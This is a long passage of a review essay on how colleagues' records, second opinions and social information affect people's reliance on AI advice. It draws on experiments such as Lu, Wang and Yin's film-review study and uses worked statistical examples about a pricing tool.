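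Other participants also saw the AI's reasoning, and the extra rating helped them less, by 16.2 points when the reasoning was brief and 15.0 when it was long. They kept agreeing with the AI more often, even though they knew what it was missing. This is a concern for screens like Scout Inc.'s, which put a technical explanation next to colleagues' comments. The Scout Inc. screen shows a list of features, which differs from a language model's step-by-step reasoning, but a persuasive explanation could make sellers pay less attention to what their colleagues knew.

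#### Weighing the extra information

People are often bad at combining their own information with an algorithm's advice. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) describes a habit called naïve advice weighting, in which people average their own estimate with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time. Suppose a seller thinks $80 is right, the AI recommends $100, and the seller always goes halfway. The seller will offer $90 whether the $80 came from a vague feeling or from a call in which the client said it could not pay more than $80. In the second case, the seller should ignore the AI, because compromising will lose the sale.

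In an experiment on predicting demand for 20 products, this habit increased prediction error by between 20% and 61%. Telling people which features the algorithm used cut their error by 25%, and a further intervention encouraging them to depart from the algorithm only based on their private information cut it by 34%. A pricing tool could easily apply this by listing its inputs beside each comment.

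Pointing out what the model lacks does not always improve decisions, though. In an online experiment, *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) used prompts to tell people about relevant factors that were unavailable to the model. The prompts changed how people combined these factors with the model's output but did not necessarily improve their predictions, and the effect varied with how much they already knew about the subject. A person who knows that something is missing still has to judge how much it should change the answer.

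Another common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but they also treated them as independent of their own judgment, although both came partly from the same X-ray. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out when that second mistake makes advice harmful. Let *p* be the precision of what a person already knows, which is one divided by their expected squared error, and let *a* be the precision of the AI's advice. If λ stands for the strength of the overlap that the person ignores, the expected squared error with the advice is

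1/(*p* + *a*) + 2λ*a*/(*p* + *a*)²

Without the advice, the expected squared error is 1/*p*. When λ is below one half, the advice always helps. When λ is above one half, the advice does harm if *a* is smaller than (2λ − 1)*p*, that is, when the advice is weak and mostly repeats what the person knew. For example, with *p* = 1, *a* = 0.4 and λ = 0.9, following the advice raises the error by about 8%.

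Colleagues' comments could cause the same problem. Jess's remark about pandemic budget cuts, for example, may have repeated something the interviewees had already allowed for in their first price. If they took it as new evidence, they lowered the price twice for the same reason. Advice is safest when its mistakes differ from the user's own. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that if an AI's errors tend to go in the opposite direction from a person's, there are ways of combining their judgments that guarantee better decisions on average.

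A company could also redesign the AI's advice instead of adding information around it. In a hiring game in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), only the participants knew an applicant's role and only the algorithm knew the applicant's personality type. Participants did best with recommendations designed to complement what they knew, outperforming participants who received the algorithm's most accurate predictions, as well as people or the algorithm alone.

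#### Evidence from workplaces

In all these experiments, people receive the missing information as a clear fact about the case, but in ordinary work someone has to find it out first. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined how college advisers found it out at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at academic risk. Over four years, five advisers held 5,269 meetings with students, used a list of 20 actions to record what they did, and wrote 1,888 optional comments.

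Schechtman and colleagues found that, for five actions, the advisers' choice was related to a student's later results even after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. They estimate that advisers plausibly used additional context in about two out of three interventions. The comments mention money troubles, personal circumstances and career goals. The program improved grades and graduation rates in a randomised trial, but it combined advisers, software and regular reviews. The researchers prove that the records cannot establish the advisers' extra knowledge as the cause of the improvement.

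The advisers' notes are close to what social transparency would collect, since they record an action and sometimes the circumstances behind it. But the study examined advisers who had gathered the information themselves, so it doesn't establish whether another adviser would have decided better after reading the notes.

Two studies of real prices give reason to be careful about sellers' private knowledge. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, researchers modelled each salesperson's pricing policy at an aluminium retailer. In a field experiment, showing salespeople the price from their own model raised profits, although the model lacked their private knowledge of the deal. The researchers attribute the gain to fewer biases that vary over time. A seller's departures from their usual policy reflect both useful knowledge and noise, and here removing the noise was worth more than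 keeping the knowledge.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) studied staff who overrode pricing algorithms at one of Europe's largest online retailers, in two field experiments covering around 700,000 products. Some overrides improved the company's results and others harmed them. An algorithm could predict which were likely to help, so the company could keep those and block the rest. A tool that shows colleagues' past decisions could use similar predictions to choose which ones to display, if the company has recorded enough results to learn from.

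## Judging the AI's reliability from other people's experience

Colleagues' records contain evidence about the AI as well as about clients, and Ehsan et al. argue that this evidence can calibrate users' trust in two ways. First, users can infer how reliable the AI is from its track record, meaning how its past recommendations turned out. Second, users can trust the AI because people they trust use it or accept its advice, which is called transitive trust.

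Only the track record depends directly on the AI's accuracy. If a pricing tool starts recommending prices that clients refuse, its record will show more failures, and readers will have reason to trust it less. But colleagues may keep using the tool because their employer requires it or because it saves them time. A user who relies on their example would then trust a bad tool as much as a good one.

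### What a track record can show

Interviewees felt the past cases gave them a better idea of the AI's limits than technical performance figures did. One, who designs AI explanations, called the cases "a reality check" and trusted the AI less after seeing them. But the Scout Inc. screen showed only three cases, which is very little evidence about a tool's reliability.

Suppose the AI was right in one of three past cases, and the reader starts with no idea how accurate it is, treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). After *s* successes in *n* cases, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 2/5, or 0.40. The 95% interval, which contains the true accuracy with 95% probability, runs from about 0.07 to 0.81. The AI still has a 31% chance of being right more often than wrong. If it had been right in 33 of 100 cases, the estimate would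 be 0.33 and the interval about 0.25 to 0.43.

Companies usually test a tool before they deploy it, so few users start with no information about its accuracy. Most participants in *EUCA* (2021), a project on explaining AI to people without technical training, wanted to know a system's accuracy on test data before they would trust it. They also asked for peer reviews and endorsements. If a seller knows that the pricing tool was right in 80 of 100 test cases, and then reads about three more cases in which it was right once, the total becomes 81 of 103, or about 79%. A seller who stops trusting the tool because of those three cases is overreacting, unless something like a pandemic has made the test data unrepresentative.

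A larger log gives a more precise estimate, but the estimate will be wrong if the cases are unrepresentative. Colleagues have more reason to write about difficult cases than easy ones. In this invented example, an AI handles both:

| | Share of all cases | AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine cases** | 80% | 90% |
| **Borderline cases** | 20% | 60% |
| **All cases** | 100% | 84% |

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of routine cases and 60% of borderline ones, and 20% of cases are borderline. If colleagues record only borderline cases, the log will show an accuracy of 60%, however long it gets, which is far too low for routine cases. A user whose own judgment is right 75% of the time in both kinds of case might read the log and ignore the AI altogether. That user would be right 75% of the time, but would be right 84% of the time by always following the AI. Following the AI only in routine cases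 would be best, at 87%, but this requires knowing which kind of case the log describes and which kind the user is facing.

The bias is harder to correct if colleagues choose which cases to record based on the outcome. Suppose they record every error the AI makes but only a quarter of its successes. The same AI then appears to be right 57% of the time. Sorting the log by type of case no longer helps, because the apparent success rates are 69% for routine cases and 27% for borderline ones, both far too low. A company can avoid this problem by calculating success rates from every recommendation the tool makes and using colleagues' comments only to learn their reasons.

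Even a complete log doesn't show how rejected recommendations would have turned out. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations and colleagues accept 70, of which 63 succeed. The visible success rate is 90%, but this measures the AI and its users together. The 30 rejected recommendations might all have succeeded or all have failed, so the AI's true success rate could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. If the colleagues are good at spotting bad recommendations, the true rate will be near the lower end, and a newcomer who accepts everything because of the 90% figure will do worse than they did.

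The size of this gap depends on the work. In pricing, if a seller offers less than the AI recommended and still loses the sale, the recommended price would usually have failed too. In radiology, a biopsy can show whether the AI was right about a tumour, but a radiologist who dismisses the AI's warning is less likely to order one. A company could also ask experts to review a random sample of rejected recommendations, much as two pharmacists reviewed overrides in Riyadh, but the experts may be wrong too.

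*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to plan for trust calibration throughout a product's use, but a long record can slow users' adjustment to a new version of the AI after an update. If the old version was right in 60 of 100 cases and the new one is right in 17 of its first 20, the combined record shows 64%, although the new version's rate is 85%. Showing only the new version's cases fixes this but leaves a much smaller sample. Ehsan and colleagues list the effect of social transparency on trust over long periods of use as a topic for future research.

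Readers may also interpret the same record differently depending on whether they attribute it to a person or a machine. Caltech's *Assessing Others* describes brain-imaging research by Boorman and colleagues on how people judge the expertise of human and computer agents. A brain signal associated with updating beliefs about expertise was stronger for humans when the agent was correct and the participant had agreed with it, and stronger for algorithms when the agent was incorrect and the participant had disagreed with it. Each result in a social transparency record involves both a colleague and an AI, so readers might credit the colleague with the successes and blame the AI for the failures, although a brain signal does not measure trust in a workplace tool.

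### When colleagues' trust is a good guide

Transitive trust came up often in the interviews. One cybersecurity interviewee said that knowing what a senior analyst had done with a recommendation could be "the difference maker". Ehsan and colleagues note that following such cues is quicker and easier than working out how well the AI performs. They expect the cues to be especially important in helping new users trust and adopt a system.

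Whether a colleague's use of an AI is good evidence of its reliability depends on why the colleague uses it. Suppose half of all pricing tools are good, with prices that are right 85% of the time, and half are poor, with prices that are right 60% of the time. If Owen knows nothing else about a new tool, he should expect it to be right 72.5% of the time. He then hears that his colleague Ruth has used it for a year. If Ruth was free to drop it and saw how her sales turned out, she might have kept 90% of good tools and 30% of poor ones. Her continued use then raises the probability that the tool is good from 50% to 75%, and Owen's estimate of its accuracy from 72.5% to about 79%.

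If the company requires Ruth to use the tool, she would have kept it whether it was good or poor, so Owen's estimate should stay at 72.5%. Most interviewees were in this situation, so their colleagues' use of an AI system told them little. Owen also learns nothing from another seller who adopted the tool only because Ruth had, a problem that can grow into an information cascade.

Owen can therefore reasonably rely on Ruth if she chose the tool freely, sees her results and has clients like his. Her example is most useful when he is new and has no record to examine, but it does not help him find the 15% of prices that even a good tool gets wrong.

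People rely on institutions in a similar way. *Social Explainability of AI* (Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues, 2022) points out that most passengers board planes without understanding how they work or knowing the pilot, because they trust the authorities that regulate flying. It tested "social" explanations of AI, which covered external certification, data security and privacy, not colleagues' decisions. People with low digital literacy trusted an AI system least when given purely technical explanations, and social explanations worked best for them.

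Trust in aviation is reasonable because inspectors check aircraft and investigators examine crashes, so an unsafe aircraft is likely to lose its certificate. An AI certificate deserves similar trust only if the certifier tests the system and can withdraw approval. Kroeger and colleagues measured how much people trusted the AI, and an undeserved certificate might have raised that trust as much as a deserved one.

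Ehsan and colleagues also suggest that coworkers' names and comments calibrate trust by adding a human element. Some interviewees liked this "humanizing effect" and thought it would make the AI seem like a support rather than a replacement. It is hard to see how that would improve calibration, since a coworker's photograph looks the same beside a good recommendation and a bad one. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes research in which people found more human-like systems more trustworthy but were no better at calibrating their trust. Human-like machines differ from records of human coworkers, but both can make a system more appealing without showing how accurate it is. The review found mixed results for transparency in general.

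### More trust is not better-calibrated trust

*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) used the term "social transparency" in an experiment two years before the proposal for social transparency in AI, which Justin Weisz also co-wrote. In the experiment, 320 people recruited online each read two short descriptions of decisions involving AI, one about a meal plan and the other about a prison sentence. The descriptions varied in seven respects, including whether a person or the AI made the final decision and whether anyone could examine how the model worked. Participants rated each process on several four-point scales, giving 640 sets of ratings.

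Ashoori and Weisz used "social transparency" to mean information about decisions made for other people. In the sentencing scenario, participants read that information about recommendations for other defendants either would or would not be available. This differs from a record of how other judges responded to the AI's recommendations. Its purpose also differs, since seeing other people's outcomes might reveal that a model is biased.

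The table compares how much four kinds of information affected ratings of trustworthiness. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for, after controlling for the others.

| Information | Rating without it | Rating with it | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How the model was trained and tested** | 2.0 | 2.4 | .10 |
| **How the model reaches its decisions (interpretability)** | 2.1 | 2.4 | .07 |
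| **Decisions made for other people** | 2.2 | 2.3 | .01 |
| **The model's confidence** | 2.2 | 2.3 | Below .01, not statistically significant |

Information about other people's decisions also had a small effect on the other scales. Ratings of the process rose from 2.6 to 2.7 for reliability, from 2.3 to 2.5 for technical competence, and from 2.1 to 2.3 for how much participants liked it. One participant said that without such information, a judge could not tell whether a recommendation was consistent with others. Knowing this would be useful, but a model can be consistently too harsh.

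These small effects are weak evidence against social transparency as Ehsan and colleagues conceived it. Participants read only a promise of information about other cases and never saw the cases. A real record might have raised their trust much more, or lowered it if the sentences in those cases looked unfair. The experiment also cannot show whether any of the information brought trust into line with the AI's accuracy, because the AI in the scenarios had no actual accuracy. The same promise would presumably have raised ratings of a very inaccurate model. Ashoori and Weisz acknowledge that they treated more trust as better, and they urge researchers to ask when people should distrust AI and how designers could help them do so.

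Information about what other people did had a larger effect in *Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018). Participants solved timed mazes for money and could pay for help from an algorithm they knew to be imperfect. Learning that others had adopted the algorithm affected whether they bought it more than information about its accuracy did, and required less mental effort.

People attended more to popularity than to accuracy, which seems to be a reason for caution about transitive trust. But participants who used the algorithm after learning about others' use also became more engaged and did better at the mazes, while those who adopted it without any information engaged little and did worse. Alexander and colleagues suggest that giving people a reason to monitor the algorithm improves performance. Their results support showing people that others use a system, at least when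 the system is worth using. A test of calibration would also need an equally popular bad algorithm, to see whether people still bought its help.

The effect probably varies between users as well. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) recommends rating how likely each cue on a screen is to calibrate the trust of a particular kind of user. In its example of a health product, explanations may lead a user called Eric, who has a positive attitude towards AI, to trust the product too much. The paper advises watching people like him use the system while they think aloud. The same method could show whether new sellers read colleagues' reasons or only notice that a director accepted the price.

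### Persuading people and informing them

Researchers who study recommender systems, which suggest things like films and music, can test whether an explanation persuades people or informs them. They can ask people how much they expect to like an item, then find out how much they like it once they have tried it. A persuasive explanation raises the expectation, while an informative one makes it more accurate.

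*Do Social Explanations Work?* (Sharma and Cosley, 2013) describes two earlier studies. In 2000, Herlocker and colleagues compared 21 ways of explaining film recommendations and found that a chart of similar users' ratings made people most willing to see a film. In 2005, Bilgic and Mooney found that explanations that persuade people to try an item can be poor at helping them estimate its quality. They argued that a recommender should aim for accurate estimates instead of promoting its recommendations.

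Sharma and Cosley then tested social explanations for music with 237 people. Each participant picked at least 30 unfamiliar artists that their Facebook friends had "liked". The researchers showed each artist's name and picture with one of five kinds of social information, and participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to check the artist out. At least three days later, 175 of them returned to listen to songs by some of these artists, this time without the social information, and rated how much they liked them.

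| Information shown | Mean interest before listening | Mean liking after listening |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of a random friend who liked the artist** | 2.08 | 4.57 |
| **Number of friends who did** | 2.12 | 4.14 |
| **Number of all Facebook users who did** | 2.36 | 4.86 |
| **Name of a close friend who did** | 2.52 | 4.57 |
| **Name of a close friend and number of friends** | 2.71 | 4.63 |

A close friend's name made people slightly more interested than a random friend's, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. After listening, the differences between the five groups were not statistically significant. The correlation between interest and later liking was only 0.17, so interest accounted for about 3% of the variation in liking. Friends' names could persuade people somewhat, but did little to help them predict what they would enjoy.

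The experiment compared ways of presenting a friend's endorsement. Every artist on a participant's list was one that some friend liked, so the study doesn't show that friends' tastes are useless as a guide. Participants also had little to go on besides a name and a picture. Several said that a friend's name helped only if they knew the friend's taste, and one admitted ruling out artists because of who liked them, which "may be an incorrect judgment".

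Sharma and Cosley suggest showing how similar a friend's taste is to the user's, or how much the friend knows about music. A pricing tool could similarly show how closely Ruth's clients resemble Owen's and how often her departures from the AI's price have led to a sale.

### What software developers learn from each other

Software developers already discuss AI tools in public, so researchers can study how they use each other's experience without relying on an imagined scenario. In *It would work for me too*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 developers who read or posted about AI coding assistants online. They then showed 11 other developers mock-ups of community features for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types.

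The interviewees wanted detailed examples of someone using a tool on a real project, including the request, the AI's suggestion and the result. Many thought it was important to see failures too. One had read a post claiming that the assistant Tabnine wrote 20% to 30% of the code in a file. This interviewee found that Tabnine mostly just completed lines, was disappointed and stopped using it. Another watched a video of both successes and failures with an assistant called Kite and started with lower expectations. A third learned from other users that Kite was weak in some programming languages and adjusted their own use of it.

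The last example is closest to calibrated trust, because the developer learned where the tool was likely to fail. The disappointed Tabnine user shows how a selective track record can cause too much trust at first and perhaps too little later. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's trust matched the tools' accuracy.

Developers also used quicker signals, such as votes and badges. One was willing to copy code from someone with "all the badges," assuming they probably knew what they were doing. Another pointed out that a thousand people might vote for a solution while two or three commenters, who might be the specialists, warn of a security threat. A system that shows only the vote count would hide that warning.

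The Copilot mock-ups included statistics on how many users had accepted, edited or rejected a suggestion. One developer was inclined to use a piece of code after seeing that 578 other people had used or at least seen it. Others were sceptical. One said that code with a bug in their own project would be a complete failure for them, whatever its acceptance rate. Another often rejected suggestions because they were only experimenting with Copilot and never meant to keep the code.

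Developers who are only experimenting with an AI system can distort its acceptance rate considerably. Suppose 100 developers receive a suggestion, 40 accept it and 60 reject it, but 25 of those who rejected it were only experimenting. The overall acceptance rate is 40%, but among the 75 who were deciding whether to use the code, it is 53%. Participants wanted to see the most common reasons for each choice beside the numbers, and some indication of how similar other users' problems were to their own. The mock-ups also included the share of suggestions that later passed tests, which is better evidence of quality than acceptance because it does not depend on other developers' opinions of the code.

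Cheng and colleagues carried out both studies in the summer of 2022, and what developers wrote then about Copilot's mistakes is a poor guide to today's coding assistants. But the interviewees' main safeguard, trying to reproduce what others had reported, works with any version. They were frustrated when posts left out the settings or project details they needed to do this. A developer who can repeat someone's request and run the resulting code no longer has to rely on that person's account. Owen can't test Ruth's sale this way, because he can't go back to her client and offer the price she rejected.

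## Experiments that show a peer's judgment beside the AI's advice

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested whether other people's opinions help someone who cannot check them. Participants saw an AI's prediction and then decided whether a film review with a known answer was positive or negative. Some also saw a second opinion, which was another person's or model's judgment of the same review. The researchers ran three randomised experiments, with 428, 516 and 336 people, and registered their measures and analyses in advance.

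There is some reason to expect second opinions to help, because in psychology experiments people who rely badly on one adviser often decide better with a second, especially if the two judge independently. An investor about to follow an AI's stock tip might think harder after seeing that other investors disagree. But the investor might also treat the disagreement as a crude sign that the AI is bad, and stop following it even when it is right.

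### Twenty reviews and three kinds of peer

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They all judged the same 20 film reviews, each 280 to 300 words long. The correct answer came from the reviewer's star rating. The AI was right on 15 reviews and wrong on 5, because Lu and colleagues avoided a very accurate model so that they would have enough errors to study.

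The second opinions came from a pilot study in which 34 other workers judged the same reviews without seeing the AI's predictions. From these workers, the researchers picked the three who agreed with the AI most often (77% of the time on average), three who agreed about half the time, and the three who agreed least (30%). In the first experiment, a control group saw only the AI's predictions. The other participants also saw, for each review, the judgment of one peer chosen at random from the high-, medium- or low-agreement trio.

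The researchers measured over-reliance as a share of the AI's wrong predictions and under-reliance as a share of its right ones. Peers' judgments reduced over-reliance, with effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation) of 0.26 for high-agreement peers, 0.31 for medium and 0.44 for low. They also increased under-reliance, with effect sizes of 0.14, 0.17 and 0.22 respectively. An effect size of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

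With high-agreement peers, over-reliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.1. Overall accuracy would fall by 1.6 percentage points, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Over 20 reviews, the average participant would gain 0.6 correct answers where the AI was wrong and lose 0.9 where it was right.

If the same two changes occurred with other AI systems, second opinions would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than 66% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would lower accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. They could still be worthwhile where over-reliance is the more harmful mistake. For the AI in the experiment, they would be worthwhile if following a wrong prediction did more than about 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

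Participants who saw medium- or low-agreement peers spent longer on each review. Those with low-agreement peers were more confident in their correct answers than the control group was. Confidence in wrong answers did not differ significantly between any two groups. The Scout Inc. interviewees had also become more confident, but nobody could check whether their confidence was justified.

The median participant in the first film-review experiment finished in 176 seconds. Reading all 20 reviews in that time would require a speed of about 2,000 words a minute, so most people must have skimmed them or relied on the advice without reading much. Lu and colleagues point out that paid workers who label data with AI assistance behave like this too. A seller preparing an important bid would presumably be more careful and better able to judge whether a colleague's objection makes sense.

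### How people responded to disagreement

To see how participants responded to individual opinions, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that someone follows the AI in a given situation. When the AI was right and there was no second opinion, the estimate was 1.93 on the model's scale. A high-agreement peer who disagreed lowered it by 1.21, to 0.72. The formula 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*) converts these values into probabilities of 87% and 67%. The same calculation gives the other figures for a typical participant and review:

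| | Follows the AI when it is right | Follows the AI when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **No second opinion** | 87% | 79% |
| **High-agreement peer agrees with the AI** | 83% | 71% |
| **High-agreement peer disagrees with the AI** | 67% | 55% |

A peer's disagreement with the AI cut the odds that people followed it by 70% when the AI was right and by 68% when it was wrong, so participants barely distinguished good objections from bad ones. A peer's agreement did not make people follow the AI more. When the AI was right, the rate at which people followed it fell from 87% to 83%, which was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people followed it significantly less, even though the peer had made the same mistake.

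Lu and colleagues suggest that participants could rely less on the AI even when a peer agreed with it because they used the overall level of agreement as a rough guide to the AI's accuracy. Someone who has watched peers contradict the AI on several reviews may trust it less on the next one, even if that peer agrees with it.

#### How good the peers were

Whether it was reasonable to listen to a disagreeing peer depends on how often the peers were right. A peer's highest possible accuracy can be worked out from how often they agreed with the AI, which got 15 of the 20 reviews right. Each review had only two possible answers, so a peer was right when they agreed with a correct AI answer or disagreed with a wrong one. A peer who agreed with the AI on 30% of the reviews agreed on 6. At best, the AI was right on all 6 and the peer correctly disagreed on the 5 it got wrong, which gives the peer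 11 correct answers, or 55%.

The actual result was worse. Lu and colleagues report how often the peers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, from which the other two columns follow:

| Peers | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Peers' own accuracy | How often the AI was right when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | 82% | 60% | 72% | 57% |
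| **Medium agreement** | 51% | 47% | 52% | 73% |
| **Low agreement** | 31% | 27% | 42% | 74% |

The low-agreement peers did no better than chance. The AI was right on 75% of all reviews and on 74% of those where these peers disagreed with it, so their disagreement was almost no evidence that the AI was wrong. Participants nonetheless followed the AI's correct predictions less often after seeing this disagreement, at 73% instead of 87%. Disagreement from a high-agreement peer deserved some weight, since it lowered the chance that the AI was right from 75% to 57%. Even then, someone with no view of their own should have followed the AI.

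The participants could not have known this, because they had no information about the accuracy of the AI or the peers. The experiment is therefore a fair test of showing people a stranger's opinion, but too harsh if the opinion would come from a competent colleague. It also can't separate the effect of more disagreement from the effect of worse advice, because the peers who disagreed more were also less accurate. Second opinions from senior analysts who rejected an AI's advice in 70% of cases because it was usually wrong would be very different from those peers' opinions.

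### Human and AI second opinions

In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinions came from another crowd worker and told others that they came from a different AI model. All of the opinions were actually the pilot workers' judgments. Half of the participants who saw second opinions got them from high-agreement peers, and the other half got them from low-agreement peers.

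All four combinations of label and agreement level lowered overall reliance on the AI and raised under-reliance. Over-reliance fell in every group except the one that saw high-agreement opinions labelled as AI. Accuracy was significantly lower than in the control group when high-agreement opinions were labelled as AI and when low-agreement opinions were labelled as human. Because each label was involved in one of these losses, they don't suggest that either source is safer. The label had no significant main effect on any measure of reliance, and its effect didn't depend on the level of agreement.

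This experiment also weakens the evidence that agreeing and disagreeing opinions affect people differently. When the AI was right, high-agreement opinions reduced the estimated probability that people followed it from 85% to between 77% and 79%, whether or not the opinions agreed with it and however they were labelled. It is hard to explain why people followed a right prediction an estimated 55% of the time when a low-agreement opinion labelled as AI agreed with it, but 70% of the time when the opinion disagreed. The researchers describe these regressions as exploratory, and the exact effect sizes deserve little confidence. However, agreement did not increase reliance in either experiment.

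*Guidance Source Matters* (2025) notes that other research on whether people prefer human or AI advice has had mixed results. Part of the reason may be that the source affects what people think of advice more than how they use it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labeled as AI, but the label didn't affect their accuracy or reliance. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but also more sycophantic. Donations didn't differ between the two groups, or from those of people who got no advice, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the source matters when advice does change decisions.

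Agreement can have a large effect when it supports an answer people have already given. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from AI advisers. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in only 3.9% of opportunities overall, but in 64.5% of those where one AI confirmed their own wrong answer. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams that had been correct abandoned theirs in over 10% of cases, compared with 1.7% overall. The film-review participants saw the AI's prediction before committing to an answer, so that experiment could not show what happens when a peer confirms someone's first impression. A seller who already wants to offer a discount and finds that a colleague did the same is in a similar position to a quiz team whose answer an AI confirmed.

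### Showing second opinions on request

Second opinions did the most harm when a peer wrongly contradicted a correct AI. Designers can't hide them only in those cases, because they don't know in advance when the AI will be correct. So for the third experiment, Lu and colleagues added a button for requesting a peer's judgment, hoping that participants would use it mainly when they had reason to doubt the AI.

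Only 31 participants in the high-agreement group (34%) and 44 in the low-agreement group (39%) asked for a second opinion even once. Among everyone who had the button, under-reliance was still higher than in the control group (*d* = 0.12 and 0.16), while over-reliance and accuracy did not differ significantly. This comparison is between randomly assigned groups, so it is the most trustworthy result of the experiment, and it does not support offering second opinions on request.

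The results look better among people who asked at least once. Those who asked for high-agreement peers' judgments followed 47% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 61% for similar people in the control group, and their under-reliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but this difference was not statistically significant, and copying the AI every time would have achieved 75%. Those who asked for low-agreement peers' judgments also became less over-reliant, but they became more under-reliant, and their accuracy did not change significantly.

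People chose whether to ask for a second opinion, so those who asked may already have differed from the control group. They had less education and less programming knowledge than those who never asked. The researchers paired each of them with a similar person in the control group, based on age, gender, education and other traits, including the score on a short test of careful reasoning. But pairing cannot account for traits that nobody measured. For example, people who asked may have taken the task more seriously, and might have resisted the AI's mistakes without a second opinion. The promising result also rests on only 31 pairs.

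People also didn't ask at especially useful moments. Those in the high-agreement group who used the button asked on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. At these rates, 27% of their requests would concern a wrong prediction, compared with 25% if they had pressed the button at random. Experts may be better at choosing when to ask. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some highly experienced clinicians said they consulted AI only in the few cases where they were still unsure after using their own judgment, and they compared this to asking a colleague.

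Lu and colleagues suggest alternatives to a button, such as showing second opinions only when the AI's reported confidence is low, or replacing one random peer's judgment with the majority view of several. If three peers are each right 72% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 81% of the time. Colleagues who share training or read each other's comments will often make the same mistakes, which would reduce this gain.

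### How second opinions differ from a social transparency record

A colleague's entry in a pricing tool would include much that the film-review participants never saw, but it would lack the advantage of an independent judgment of the current case.

| | Second opinion on a film review | Social transparency record |
|---|---|---|
| **Case** | The same review | An earlier, similar case |
| **AI's advice** | The peer never saw it | The colleague accepted or rejected it |
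| **Reason** | None | A written comment |
| **Result** | None | How the decision turned out |
| **Person** | An unknown crowd worker | A colleague with a name and job title |

The pilot workers' agreement with the AI was informative because they had not seen its prediction. A colleague who sees the AI's price before choosing one may agree simply because it was on the screen. *From Tool to Teammate* illustrates this problem with the roles reversed, in a trial where an AI gave diagnoses either before or after clinicians gave theirs. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's output in 3% of cases when the AI went first, but in 48% when it had been given them. A tool could preserve some independence by asking colleagues for their own price before showing them the AI's.

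Seeing that colleagues have followed an AI may also affect people differently from seeing colleagues' separate answers. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) describes an earlier finding by Bogard and Shu that people's aversion to algorithms reversed when the social norm favoured using them. Records showing that most colleagues accepted the AI's advice might therefore raise reliance, even though the pilot workers' agreement did not.

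Knowing who gave an opinion could help people decide when to follow it. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* describes interviews in which pathologists said they adjust their response to a colleague's second opinion according to that colleague's experience, strengths and weaknesses. The film-review participants had to give equal credence to a peer who was right 72% of the time and one who was right 42% of the time, at least until they noticed how often the peers contradicted the AI.

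#### Adding reasons

Lu and colleagues propose showing the reasons behind peers' judgments, so that people can work out who is right instead of counting votes. Later experiments have mostly tested reasons supplied by an AI. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI recommendations on moral choices had little influence without a justification, but with one they swayed people about as much as a human majority did. Because moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, this result can't show whether following the advice improved people's choices.

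On tasks with known answers, AI-written reasons have helped little. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested adding a language model's analysis of the task to an AI model's recommendation. Neither presenting the analysis all at once nor revealing it step by step significantly changed accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, the AI's reasoning even led people to use their own knowledge less. A colleague's comment might work better if it contains a fact that the AI lacks, but these experiments did not test that.

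*The Effect of Social Information on Reliance and Efficacy in AI-assisted Prediction* (Alsobay, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which people used an algorithm's advice on a series of tasks. Some participants talked directly with peers, and others saw summaries of peers' decisions. Conversation lets people exchange reasons and ask questions, which a crowd worker's one-word verdict does not. On average, neither kind of social information directly affected trust in the algorithm, although both changed how much performance feedback and explanations of the model affected that trust. Alsobay also found no effect on how well people used the algorithm's advice. This adds to the doubt that peers' input improves decisions by itself, though peers who know no more about a case than the participant have little to add to a conversation.

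### Professionals and their colleagues' decisions

The crowd workers followed most of the AI's wrong predictions, so there was a lot of over-reliance to reduce. Experts can instead rely on the AI too little. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an online experiment with dermatologists, who kept their own correct judgment against wrong AI advice in 487 of 569 cases. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases. If a colleague's disagreement makes such users even less willing to accept the AI's advice, it will do more harm than it did to the crowd workers.

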